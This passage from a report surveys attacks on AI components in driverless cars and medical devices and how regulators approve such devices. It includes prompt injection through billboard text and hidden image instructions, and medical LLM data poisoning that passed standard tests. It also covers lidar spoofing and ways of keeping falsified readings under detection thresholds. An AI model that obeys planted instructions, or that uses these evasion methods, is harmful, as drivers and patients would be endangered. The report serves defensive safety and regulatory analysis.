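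*ATLAS* (2026) simulates such attacks on 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, with more than 460,000 lidar scans. Some of the false objects travel alongside the car, as if the attacker were in the next lane, and others stay in one place like a parked vehicle. Researchers can use the recordings to measure how often a detection model makes mistakes. Because a recorded car cannot brake or steer differently, the benchmark cannot show whether those mistakes would cause a crash.

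Other attacks target the car's estimate of its position, which it makes by comparing lidar scans. Earlier attacks often failed in streets with many buildings and other landmarks. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the false lidar points move in a planned way, which worked much better in such places. They also propose comparing the lidar estimate with one from inertial sensors, which measure the car's own movement and which a laser cannot reach. This defence detected the attacks and reduced the error in position.

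An attacker may not need a laser to fool lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to hide real objects or make false ones appear. A car could compare its lidar with its cameras, but their readings also differ in ordinary driving, for example when it is too dark for the cameras. If the car treats every difference as a possible obstacle, it may brake hard when nothing is there. A polished tanker lorry might cause similar reflections without an attacker, so engineers should cover them in the hazard analysis too.

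A successful attack on a car's lidar causes a crash only if the error carries through the rest of the driving system. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces published sensor attacks through these later steps. An attack that makes an object disappear leads to a planning error and a collision only if the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, and the attacker keeps up the interference almost continuously, close to the object, while the object is moving. An attack that fools the lidar model in most scans may therefore rarely cause a crash in a car that also has good cameras and radar. Attacks on the car's estimate of its own movement can instead make it drift or leave the road.

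### Misleading words

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text together and can describe a scene or choose an action in words. These models can read advertisements as well as road signs.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested such a model on street photographs that the researchers had edited. In one, the user had told the car to drive ahead, and a roadside billboard read "TURN RIGHT" with an arrow. The model chose to turn right. In another, the user had told the car to drive forward, and a "Road Closed" sign stood in front of it. The model chose to drive on.

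The model therefore acted on words it should have ignored, which could come from an attacker or from an ordinary advertisement for a shop round the corner. It also ignored words it should have acted on, an error that needs no attacker. Both are single examples from edited images, and no vehicle moved. In a complete car, conventional software could block a turn that would leave the road or hit another vehicle, but it would have more difficulty blocking a legal turn into a real side street that was not on the route.

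### People who block robotaxis

The only attacks described here that have repeatedly changed how driverless cars behave on public roads require no knowledge of machine learning. In 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets (Stumpf, 2023, *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*). The car treats the cone as an obstacle it must not pass and stays where it is.

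More recently, Waymo accused a man in Denver of at least 30 attacks on its cars. He reportedly blocked them with his own car, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs at them (Cuthbertson, *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*). The company sought charges in seven cases, but the district attorney considered the dispute a civil matter. Waymo put the cleaning costs at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, and Cuthbertson mentions no injuries.

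In these cases, the attacker's input did affect the whole car, making it stop. Stopping is usually the safe choice, but San Francisco officials have complained that robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles.

Accidents can also stop automated cars. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked streets, according to The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*. A good procedure for moving stopped cars would help both in a power cut and when someone stops a single car with a cone. It would have to work for many cars at once, because a power cut affects a whole district.

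### Attacks on medical models

Research on medical models has followed the same routes: the training data, the input image and the sensor.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on a large public collection of text that developers use to train language models. They replaced 0.001 per cent of the training tokens (the small units of text that models process) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the attack. When the researchers checked the models' answers against a database of established medical facts, they caught about 92 per cent of the harmful content.

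*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) describes 594 attacks on four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, using written instructions hidden in medical images. All four models were vulnerable, and some of the instructions were too faint for a person to notice. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently. An attack on a patient would also require someone to alter the image before it reached the model.

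The evidence on attacks that alter sensor readings is more theoretical. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, describe how an attacker could change glucose readings on their way from a meter to a phone, so that a model recommends the wrong insulin dose. They analysed such attacks on five FDA-cleared devices but did not carry them out.

None of this work involved patients, so it shows that models can give harmful outputs but not how often those outputs would cause harm. That depends on who or what acts on the output. If an app displays an insulin dose for the wearer to inject, an experienced wearer may notice that it is far too high. When a pump doses automatically at night, nobody makes that check, and a cap on the hourly dose becomes the main protection. A doctor who reads a language model's advice may recognise a well-known error but is less likely to spot one about a rare disease,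 where a poisoned model would also be hardest to test.

### Whether an attack has injured anyone

The table compares the main findings. Its last column describes what the whole system did, since a wrong output alone injures nobody.

| Evidence | Sample | Finding | What the whole system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless crash rate (Teoh and colleagues) | 64 crashes in 50 million miles | 68% below human drivers | Crashed, whatever the cause |
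| Construction zones (NHTSA) | 13 entries in spring 2026 | Zone missed or given too little priority | Drove into the zone |
| Medical recalls (Ren and colleagues) | 903 devices | 43 recalled | Often unknown |
| Stickers on signs (Wang and colleagues) | 30 combinations, four cars | 2 worked | Dashboard did not show the sign |
| Billboard text (*If you're waiting for a sign...*) | Edited street photographs | Model chose a wrong turn | No car involved |
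| Hidden instructions (Clusmann and colleagues) | 594 attacks, four models | All four models vulnerable | No patient involved |
| Blocked robotaxis (Cuthbertson) | At least 30 incidents | Cars trapped | Stopped, no injury mentioned |

Driverless cars have hurt people, and reports describe patients harmed by devices that use machine learning, but none of these studies, recalls and news reports attributes an injury to an attack on an AI component.

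Waymo's crash record is some evidence that attacks on automated vehicles are not a major source of harm at present. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles, compared with roughly 1,000 for human drivers over the same distance. The count includes every crash that meets Waymo's definition, whatever the cause. Even if undetected attacks caused a few of the 180, the cars still did much better than human drivers.

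A successful attack could go undetected because it could look like an ordinary failure. If a car missed a pedestrian in front of a printed pattern, investigators might record a perception error, especially if somebody had removed the pattern before they arrived. An altered glucose reading would look like a sensor fault. Investigators would have to look specifically for an attacker, and companies write many of the accident reports themselves.

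The absence of injuries from attacks is a much weaker guide to the future, because the number of attacks depends on what people decide to do. In Denver, where Waymo had little more than 100 cars, one man was apparently responsible for at least 30 incidents. If he had wanted to hurt passengers rather than cause a nuisance, the cars' earlier record would not have predicted it.

A documented injury would show that an attack on one product had worked all the way from the false input to the harm, which none of these experiments has shown. Engineers would have to raise their rating of that attack and check similar products, but they still would not know how many people were likely to try it.

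## How AI medical devices are approved

When a regulator decides whether a medical device may go on sale, no one has yet reported an accident with it, so the decision rests on documents from the manufacturer. For a connected device, these include a safety file and a security file. An insulin pump with a glucose model needs both, because either a sensor error or an intruder can cause an overdose.

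In the United States, the manufacturer applies to the FDA. If a similar device is already on the market, the manufacturer can usually file a 510(k) to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to the old one. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, and a premarket approval application is for the riskiest devices. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, covers all these routes. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may take a different approach that satisfies the law.

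### One overdose in two files

The FDA recommends both a safety risk assessment and a separate security risk assessment because the range of possible harm differs and because, as with cars, engineers cannot estimate the probability of a security incident. They instead rate exploitability, which is how easily someone could use a weakness in the device or in the systems around it.

The table shows how the overdose might appear in each file. The details are illustrative.

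| | Safety file | Security file |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Paracetamol makes the sensor read too high | An intruder sends the pump false high readings |
| Effect in the device | The model forecasts high glucose and the pump gives extra insulin | The same |
| Harm | Seizure, unconsciousness or death | The same |
| Rating of the cause | Probability: one night in 1,000 | Exploitability: what the intruder needs |
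| Control | A sensor that paracetamol does not affect | Proof that each reading comes from the wearer's own sensor |
| Evidence | Sensor tests, clinical study | Attempts by hired testers to break in |

The engineers can recalculate the risk in the safety file after each improvement. If a new sensor cuts the overdoses in the earlier example from one night in 1,000 to one in 20,000, the nightly probability of serious harm falls from one in 50,000 to one in a million. Among 10,000 wearers, that is one case every 100 nights instead of one every five.

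The security file contains no such calculation. If the pump accepts any reading sent in the right format, an intruder nearby needs only a cheap radio and some published software, and exploitability is high. If the sensor signs each reading with a secret key, the intruder has to obtain the key. Signing helps much less if all sensors share one key, because one person could extract it from a discarded sensor and publish it.

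The FDA asks manufacturers to submit their own method for scoring exploitability and the level of risk they will accept, rather than prescribing a scale. Two manufacturers could therefore rate the same weakness differently, just as the example methods for cars rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

A rating made before approval also has to remain valid for years. The FDA lets manufacturers either assume the worst case or justify a milder rating for the whole life of the device. It warns that exploitability is likely to rise over that time. Manufacturers should remove any weakness in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities already under attack.

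### Where the files meet

The FDA also asks how the manufacturer transfers security risks into the safety assessment. It refers manufacturers to two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body. TIR57 is a report on how security and safety risk management should inform each other. SW96 is a standard that sets requirements for managing security risk and uses the framework of ISO 14971, the risk management standard.

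For the pump, the security engineers would tell the safety engineers that an intruder could send false high readings all night. The safety engineers know how much insulin the pump would then deliver and how that would affect a sleeping wearer. The figure of one night in 1,000 no longer applies during an attack, but one overdose in 50 still causes serious harm. If the attack went on unnoticed for 30 nights, the chance of serious harm would be about 45 per cent (1 − 0.98^30). This figure assumes that the attack succeeds and does not include the likelihood of an attack.

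The transfer may also show that a safety measure is too weak. Suppose the wearer needs one unit of insulin an hour overnight and the pump is limited to two. This limit works well against an error that lasts an hour, but an intruder who keeps the glucose readings high for five hours can make the pump deliver five units too many. One unit lowers blood glucose by 2 to 3 mmol/L in many adults, and a normal overnight level is roughly 4 to 8 mmol/L, so five extra units could be fatal. A second limit on the total for the night would help against both the intruder and a sensor that sticks at a high value.

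Security measures can cause accidents too. If the sensor's key becomes corrupted, the pump will reject genuine readings, and a wearer whose glucose is rising may get too little insulin. The FDA expects manufacturers to check that security controls do not create new safety risks, and that safety controls do not create new security risks.

### Binding rules for connected devices

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since 29 March 2023, sets legally binding security requirements for "cyber devices". These contain software, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. A device with Bluetooth or a USB port meets this condition even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online, so the insulin pump is a cyber device.

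The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. For the pump, those systems would include the phone app and the server that sends out updates. The manufacturer must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists all the software components in the product. The list would include the program library that runs the glucose model, but it need not identify whose glucose records trained the model.

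A threat model could fill that gap. The FDA recommends a threat model that covers the whole system, including risks from suppliers, and tells manufacturers to assume that hospital networks are hostile, with intruders who can alter, drop or replay messages. If the developers bought their glucose records from another company, a thorough threat model would include that purchase.

The FDA expects more security documentation for devices with greater security risk, which may differ from the risk of the software itself. In its example, a simple thermometer with no connections needs few security controls, but one that feeds its readings to a machine that adjusts a treatment needs many more. A glucose sensor sold for occasional checks would also need more controls once a pump began to act on its readings.

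### The draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025 and has not yet finalised it. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

In the draft, the FDA asks for a description of the model detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. It also asks developers who started from a pre-trained model to identify its training data and explain how they obtained the model. The FDA suggests that clinical tests at three or more sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate.

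It also wants results for subgroups of patients, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group. Suppose the developers test the glucose model on 950 nights with adults and 50 with teenagers. It makes a dangerous forecast on 2 per cent of the adults' nights (19) and 20 per cent of the teenagers' (10). The overall rate is 2.9 per cent, close to the adults' rate, although the teenagers' rate is ten times as high.

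The draft also has a section on cybersecurity. *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists the seven AI risks that manufacturers of cyber devices should address there. The examples below show how these risks apply to the pump.

| Risk in the draft | How it might happen by accident | How someone might cause it |
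|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A clinic uploads readings in the wrong units | Someone adds false records to the training data |
| Model evasion | An unusual meal misleads the model | An intruder shapes readings to raise the forecast |
| Model inversion or theft | No obvious equivalent | Someone queries the model until they can copy it |
| Data leakage | A badly configured server exposes records | An intruder steals the records |
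| Overfitting | Developers train on too few wearers | Someone tampers with training so that the model copes badly with new wearers |
| Model bias | The records include few teenagers | Someone deletes teenagers' records |
| Performance drift | A new sensor reads slightly higher than the old one | An intruder shifts the readings a little each week |

*FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, by Hunton, another law firm, describes all of these as cyber threats. But overfitting, bias and drift can also happen without an attacker, and the FDA discusses bias and drift as ordinary failures elsewhere in the draft. A manufacturer could answer the security question about drift by pointing to its existing monitoring for ageing sensors. If that monitoring raises an alarm when the average reading changes by a certain amount in a month, an intruder who knew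 the threshold could keep the change below it.

AAMI published more specific advice in 2025 in CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning-enabled medical devices*, which covers threats that arise in data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. AAMI chose a consensus report, which is shorter than its technical reports and standards, because the threats were developing quickly. According to AAMI (2026), the FDA has added CR515 to its database of recognised standards. Manufacturers can therefore cite it, but it leaves more to their judgement than a detailed standard would.

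The draft and CR515 already seem to affect reviews. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some questions were about products with no internet connection, only a single USB port. This is a law firm's impression of its own clients' cases, and the firm has an interest in telling manufacturers they need advice. If the report is right, the FDA is asking about attacks on training data before its guidance on them is final.

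### Generative AI

Engineers can check a glucose model's prediction by comparing it with the wearer's actual glucose half an hour later. Generative AI produces text, images or other new content, which is harder to check. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two generative tools that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. In 2026, both received a Breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but is not permission to sell.

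On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the FDA's concern that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

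The FDA proposes to rate a generative AI function on two scales. The first is what the function does, from giving information to acting by itself. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. If the maker of the insulin pump added a chatbot that explains glucose readings, it would rank low on the first scale. A chatbot that recommends a dose would rank higher, and one that sets the pump would rank highest. A wrong dose could be fatal, so the last two would also rank high on the second scale.

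The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each combination would require or how the scales relate to the three existing device classes.

Neither scale covers the risk that someone will deliberately make the output wrong. A chatbot that also reads web pages could have the same rating as one that reads only the wearer's questions, even though an attacker can hide instructions in a web page. The FDA does not list cybersecurity among the topics on its web page about the paper. The February guidance still applies to these devices, so the manufacturer's security file would have to address hidden instructions.

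Many generative AI devices will be built on another company's large model. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, and it suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model that device makers could refer to. How much a device maker learned about possible tampering with the training data would then depend on what the developer chose to file. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also covers the problem of the developer changing the model after the device is on sale.

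The most disputed question is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for close monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that it will. The exchange makes some sense for accidents, since monitoring many users would reveal faults too rare to appear in a trial. It works less well for attacks, because a lack of past attacks is weak evidence that a device is secure.

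The FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice by late 2026, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them and exclude software that is not legally a medical device. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and developers of large models, which would benefit from a narrower scope. Taylor reports that drafting formal guidance on generative AI is on the FDA's priority list for the current fiscal year.

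### The European Union

In the European Union, notified bodies, which may be private or public, assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Regulation 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, puts insulin pumps that adjust their own dose in class III, the highest-risk class. Several of the general safety and performance requirements in the regulation's first annex concern security, as Filippini and Simensen (2025) explain in *Safety and security co-design with application to medical device industry*. Clause 17.2, for instance, requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, "including information security".

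The regulation makes security part of safety, but the details are in standards that are not fully harmonised with EU law. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of experts from member states, has written cybersecurity guidance that manufacturers can follow instead. Filippini and Simensen call following this guidance an attractive short cut to approval, but think it encourages manufacturers to consider security late in the design.

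The AI Act adds requirements for the model itself. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI component is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess that device. Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life, which a manufacturer may combine with the one it already has under device law. Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience to errors, faults, and attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model.

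Article 15 thus covers both causes of the insulin overdose. A notified body could ask about the paracetamol and the false readings under this article and would expect the manufacturer to have considered both for the glucose model. The Act does not specify how to combine the two answers.

The manufacturer does not need a second approval procedure for the AI. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the route for industrial machinery under Article 43 of the Act, which also applied to medical devices when the Act was adopted. The notified body follows the procedure in the product's own law and adds checks on the AI. It can ask for access to the training data and, if necessary, the model, and can require retraining if the data are inadequate. This access could help it find poisoned data, which would be hard to detect from a written description.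 But Locherer and colleagues report that notified bodies still lack systematic methods for assessing AI, and cite concerns that there may be too few notified bodies.

The European Commission has proposed two changes that would affect this route. The Act as adopted applied the high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, it proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where Articles 9 and 15 would not apply directly but the Commission would take them into account when writing further rules under device law. Until those rules existed, a notified body would assess the glucose model against device law alone.

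### The United Kingdom

A medical device needs a marking that shows it meets device law before anyone can sell it in Great Britain. The National Health Service (NHS) in England sets further requirements for digital products in two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses it. A phone app that sends an insulin pump's records to a diabetes clinic would probably fall under both.

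Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The organisation also keeps a log of hazards, rates each one by severity and likelihood, and writes a clinical safety case. The two organisations may find different hazards. The manufacturer might record that the app shows too high a forecast. The hospital might add that a night nurse who doesn't know about the pump's automatic doses could inject insulin as well.

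When NHS organisations buy digital products, they use a questionnaire called the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which assesses technical security separately from clinical safety. For security, the supplier provides evidence such as a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections like firewalls and software updates, and the results of a test in which specialists try to break in.

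Under this division, clinicians judge harm to patients and security specialists judge break-ins, but neither group is clearly responsible for checking whether the glucose model itself can be attacked. A penetration test may show that nobody can get into the app's server, and the safety case may show that the forecasts are accurate enough. The safety officer can enter "false readings sent by an intruder" in the hazard log, but would need a number that the security specialists cannot supply to rate its likelihood.

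### A case for designing both together

Filippini and Simensen argue that working on safety and security separately leaves gaps. They examine a system that treats eye cancer with a proton beam. The patient looks at a small light to keep the eye in line with the beam. A radiotherapist in another room watches a live video and presses a button to stop the beam if the eye moves. If the video freezes or arrives late, the beam may burn healthy tissue.

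The safety engineers had planned for this, so the software marks each image with its capture time, checks its age at several points and detects frozen images. Other engineers later added access controls, firewalls and monitoring of the computers for security. The manufacturer assessed the software as safe and secure.

Filippini and Simensen then asked what an intruder who had got past the firewall could do. The age check compares the time on the image with the receiving computer's clock, which is set over the network. If an intruder makes that clock ten seconds slow, an image that is ten seconds old looks new, and the radiotherapist would see an eye in the right place after the patient had looked away. The remedy is to compare the network time with other clocks and to block clock changes during treatment, which requires a redesign. The comparison would also catch a clock that had gone wrong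 by itself.

The cap on the insulin dose could have the same weakness. If the pump uses its clock to add up the insulin it has given in the last hour, an intruder could reset the total by moving the clock forward an hour. Doing this every ten minutes could make a pump limited to two units an hour give 12. A timer that nobody can set would prevent this.

Filippini and Simensen also question the common device-safety rule of analysing single faults but not two independent faults at once, because an intruder could falsify the readings and disable the cap together.

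The study supports joint design with one example, a weakness the researchers found through analysis rather than in an actual attack. They did not have another team design the same system jointly, so there is no evidence that joint design would have found the problem. A stricter threat analysis, still done separately from the safety analysis, might have been enough. Engineers who followed the FDA's advice to treat the hospital network as hostile would have had reason to ask what happens when someone alters the time signal. They would have needed the safety engineers to tell them that a wrong clock could injure a patient.

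### What reviewers could miss

The eye treatment system relies on a person watching a video, but a glucose model can have a weakness that neither its security file nor its safety file would show. Suppose someone has poisoned the training data so that the model forecasts much too high a glucose level after a rare pattern of readings. The security file looks sound because the pump can verify that every reading is genuine, and the safety file looks sound because the pattern hardly ever occurs in the clinical study. Breaking down the results by age, sex or type of diabetes would not help, because the pattern need not be linked to any of them.

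To find such a weakness, a reviewer would need to know where the training records came from and who could change them. The FDA's draft would provide some of this information, and a notified body can ask to see the data under Article 43 of the AI Act. Both reviewers would still depend on the manufacturer knowing its suppliers well.

Small changes are also easy to miss. A pump might reject a reading that jumps by 3 mmol/L in five minutes, because real glucose rarely changes that fast. An intruder who increased the error by 0.1 mmol/L with each five-minute reading would never trigger this check, yet after two hours the reading would be 2.4 mmol/L too high. An accuracy test with ordinary sensor errors would not include such a sequence, and a break-in test might end once the testers had shown that they could send a false reading.

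A reviewer could ask the manufacturer to search for the most harmful sequence of readings the pump would accept, and to report how much insulin the pump would then deliver. This would test the model, the checks on the readings and the cap together, and the result would be a dose, which a doctor can judge. The search would not prove that no worse sequence exists.

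## How automated vehicles are approved

Automated cars have separate regulations for safety and cybersecurity, whereas an insulin pump's safety and security files go to the same regulator under the same law. Both regulations come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, came into force in January 2021. On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted the first international rules on how a manufacturer must show that a car drives itself safely.

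The forum adopted the new rules in two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), because its members belong to two treaties. Members of the 1958 Agreement, including the EU, Japan and the UK, recognise each other's type approvals. In type approval, an authority examines a new model and its documents before anyone may sell it. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement, which harmonises technical rules without mutual recognition of approvals. The two versions contain identical requirements, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

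### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules apply to systems that do all the driving in at least some conditions, including those in Level 3 cars and in cars that need no driver. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, lists the main duties.

Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and handling hazards throughout the product's life. For a pedestrian detector, these procedures might specify who can stop a software release after a test car fails to detect a pedestrian. Auditors check the management system. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, which uses evidence from simulation, closed tracks and public roads to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

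Each kind of test makes up for weaknesses in the others. A simulator can run 10,000 variations of a pedestrian stepping into the road, with different speeds, distances and light levels, but its rain is only as realistic as the software that generates it. On a track, the cameras and the rain are real, but the pedestrian is a dummy and there may be time for only 50 runs. Public roads have real pedestrians, but dangerous encounters are rare.

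Manufacturers therefore have to show that their simulators are credible. They could, for example, repeat the 50 track runs in simulation. If the simulated car detects the dummy at 40 metres but the real car detects it only at 30, the simulator overestimates the car's detection range, and its results for the other 9,950 cases are doubtful.

The rules contain few fixed pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but engineers could tune the car to pass it. Without fixed tests, much depends on how well the assessors understand the safety case.

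Assessors can also run their own tests. In draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, they use the manufacturer's safety case to help choose scenarios. They may test inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it.

According to Bennett Jones, the rules assume that a car's software will not learn on the road in a way that changes how it drives. If so, the car runs the model that the authority assessed until the next update, and an attacker cannot train it to drive badly by repeatedly staging odd scenes in front of it. This does not protect against tampering with the developer's training data.

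### The competent and careful driver

An automated car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a draft under which manufacturers would explain how they define this driver and apply the comparison. The draft specifies no preferred approach, and the approach chosen can determine whether a car passes.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and any driver or system brakes at 7 m/s². The car travels about 14 metres while braking, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. A driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds stops after about 23.5 metres, just short of the pedestrian, while one who takes a second hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

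An automated car that needs 0.9 seconds to react would hit the pedestrian at about 15 km/h, so it would do better than the slower driver and worse than the quicker one. Both drivers' reaction times are plausible for a competent person, so a manufacturer that chose the slower driver for comparison would need to justify the choice.

A manufacturer could instead compare crash rates, as IIHS did for Waymo, but the human drivers in that study included people who were drunk, tired or speeding. The UN's benchmark is a careful driver, who crashes less often than average, so Waymo's lead over that benchmark would be smaller. It is hard to estimate how much smaller, because crash statistics don't record how carefully people drove when they didn't crash.

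### When the rules take effect

Reports of the adoption differed on when the rules would enter into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to do so in roughly one month. François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the rules, told AFP that they would enter into force in January 2027.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of the notice. With 62 members, at least 13 would have to object. This is unlikely, because more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. Individual countries can still opt out or start applying it later.

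By contrast, GTR 26 imposes nothing on car makers until a country writes its own rules, even after the regulation takes effect. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the vote itself establishes a global technical regulation. Each country must then begin its own procedure for adopting all or part of it, or tell the forum in writing why it cannot. Bennett Jones expected GTR 26 to take effect about a month after formal notification.

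The forum's drafting group is already preparing changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029. Its list of subjects missing from the first version includes remote assistance and connectivity, which also matter for security.

### Type approval in the EU, Japan and the UK

Once Regulation 185 applies, a manufacturer with an approval from Germany will be able to sell the same car in Japan without a second approval. Japan would then accept the German authority's assessment of the safety case. At a drafting meeting, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that only accept an approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

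The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which already require a safety management system. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that the EU adopts UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own legislation. Bennett Jones expects compliance with Regulation 185 to become a condition of sale.

The UK is adding its own requirements under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A car needs type approval and then a separate authorisation to drive itself on British roads, and companies that run driverless services need a licence. The government must also publish a statement of the safety principles that authorised cars have to meet. *Automated vehicles statement safety principles* (2026), issued in June as a consultation, includes a section on the new UN regulation. The British benchmark is a "careful and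 competent" driver, so the same evidence may support both type approval and authorisation. In 2025, ministers set the second half of 2027 as the date for the Act to take full effect.

### Self-certification in the United States and Canada

American manufacturers declare that their own cars meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve models before sale, though it can investigate defects and oversee recalls afterwards. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the federal standards do not explicitly address driverless systems and that NHTSA's guidance on them is not binding.

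The states decide who may operate a driverless car. Ahsan and colleagues sorted them into three groups, based on the rules in January 2026.

| Approach | States | What an operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | Georgia, North Carolina | Compliance with federal standards and traffic law, registration, insurance |
| Declaration to the state | Arizona, Washington | The same, plus a plan for dealing with police, a self-certification and reports |
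| Permit | California, Pennsylvania, Texas, District of Columbia | The same, plus permission before driving |

Requirements differ among the jurisdictions that require permits. California ties permission to the operational design domain and requires a second permit from another agency to carry passengers. Texas introduced its permit only in September 2025 and asks for much less detail than California does. The District of Columbia still requires a person behind the wheel.

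In Georgia, therefore, nobody outside the company has to read anything about a pedestrian detector before the car drives without a driver, whereas a German authority would see the safety case first. As a result, outsiders in the American system learn about weaknesses mainly from crashes and recalls, as with the school buses and the closed freeway lanes. This doesn't show that American cars are less safe, and Waymo built its good record under that system.

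In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on whether the draft GTR's requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with federal standards and how they would affect innovation. It sought the comments to inform the American position at the UN and any later action at home. NHTSA extended the deadline to 10 March, according to APTA (2026), the American public transport association. The United States voted for the GTR in June, which commits it to starting a domestic procedure but not to a particular result.

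The car makers' international organisation, OICA, welcomed the outcome. It told the forum that the framework connects the two treaties and their different certification systems, and asked for more harmonisation of the rules on using automated cars. In a 2025 survey that Ahsan and colleagues cite, more than 93 per cent of chief executives in the automated vehicle industry called a federal policy framework the most important step towards safe deployment. These executives have an interest in replacing many state rules with one federal set. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, is more cautious and describes the rules as a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

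Canada also relies on self-certification. Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving systems* says that the country must develop national regulations containing all or part of the UN regulation. In a consultation that closed on 1 May, Transport Canada asked whether Canadian driving conditions involve dangers that the draft overlooked.

China belongs to the same treaty, but its government approves models before sale. In January 2026 its representative told the drafting group that China was basing a national regulation on the draft GTR and that the regulation would include additional and more detailed provisions. A company selling in both Europe and China may therefore need two sets of evidence despite the common text.

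### Regulation 155

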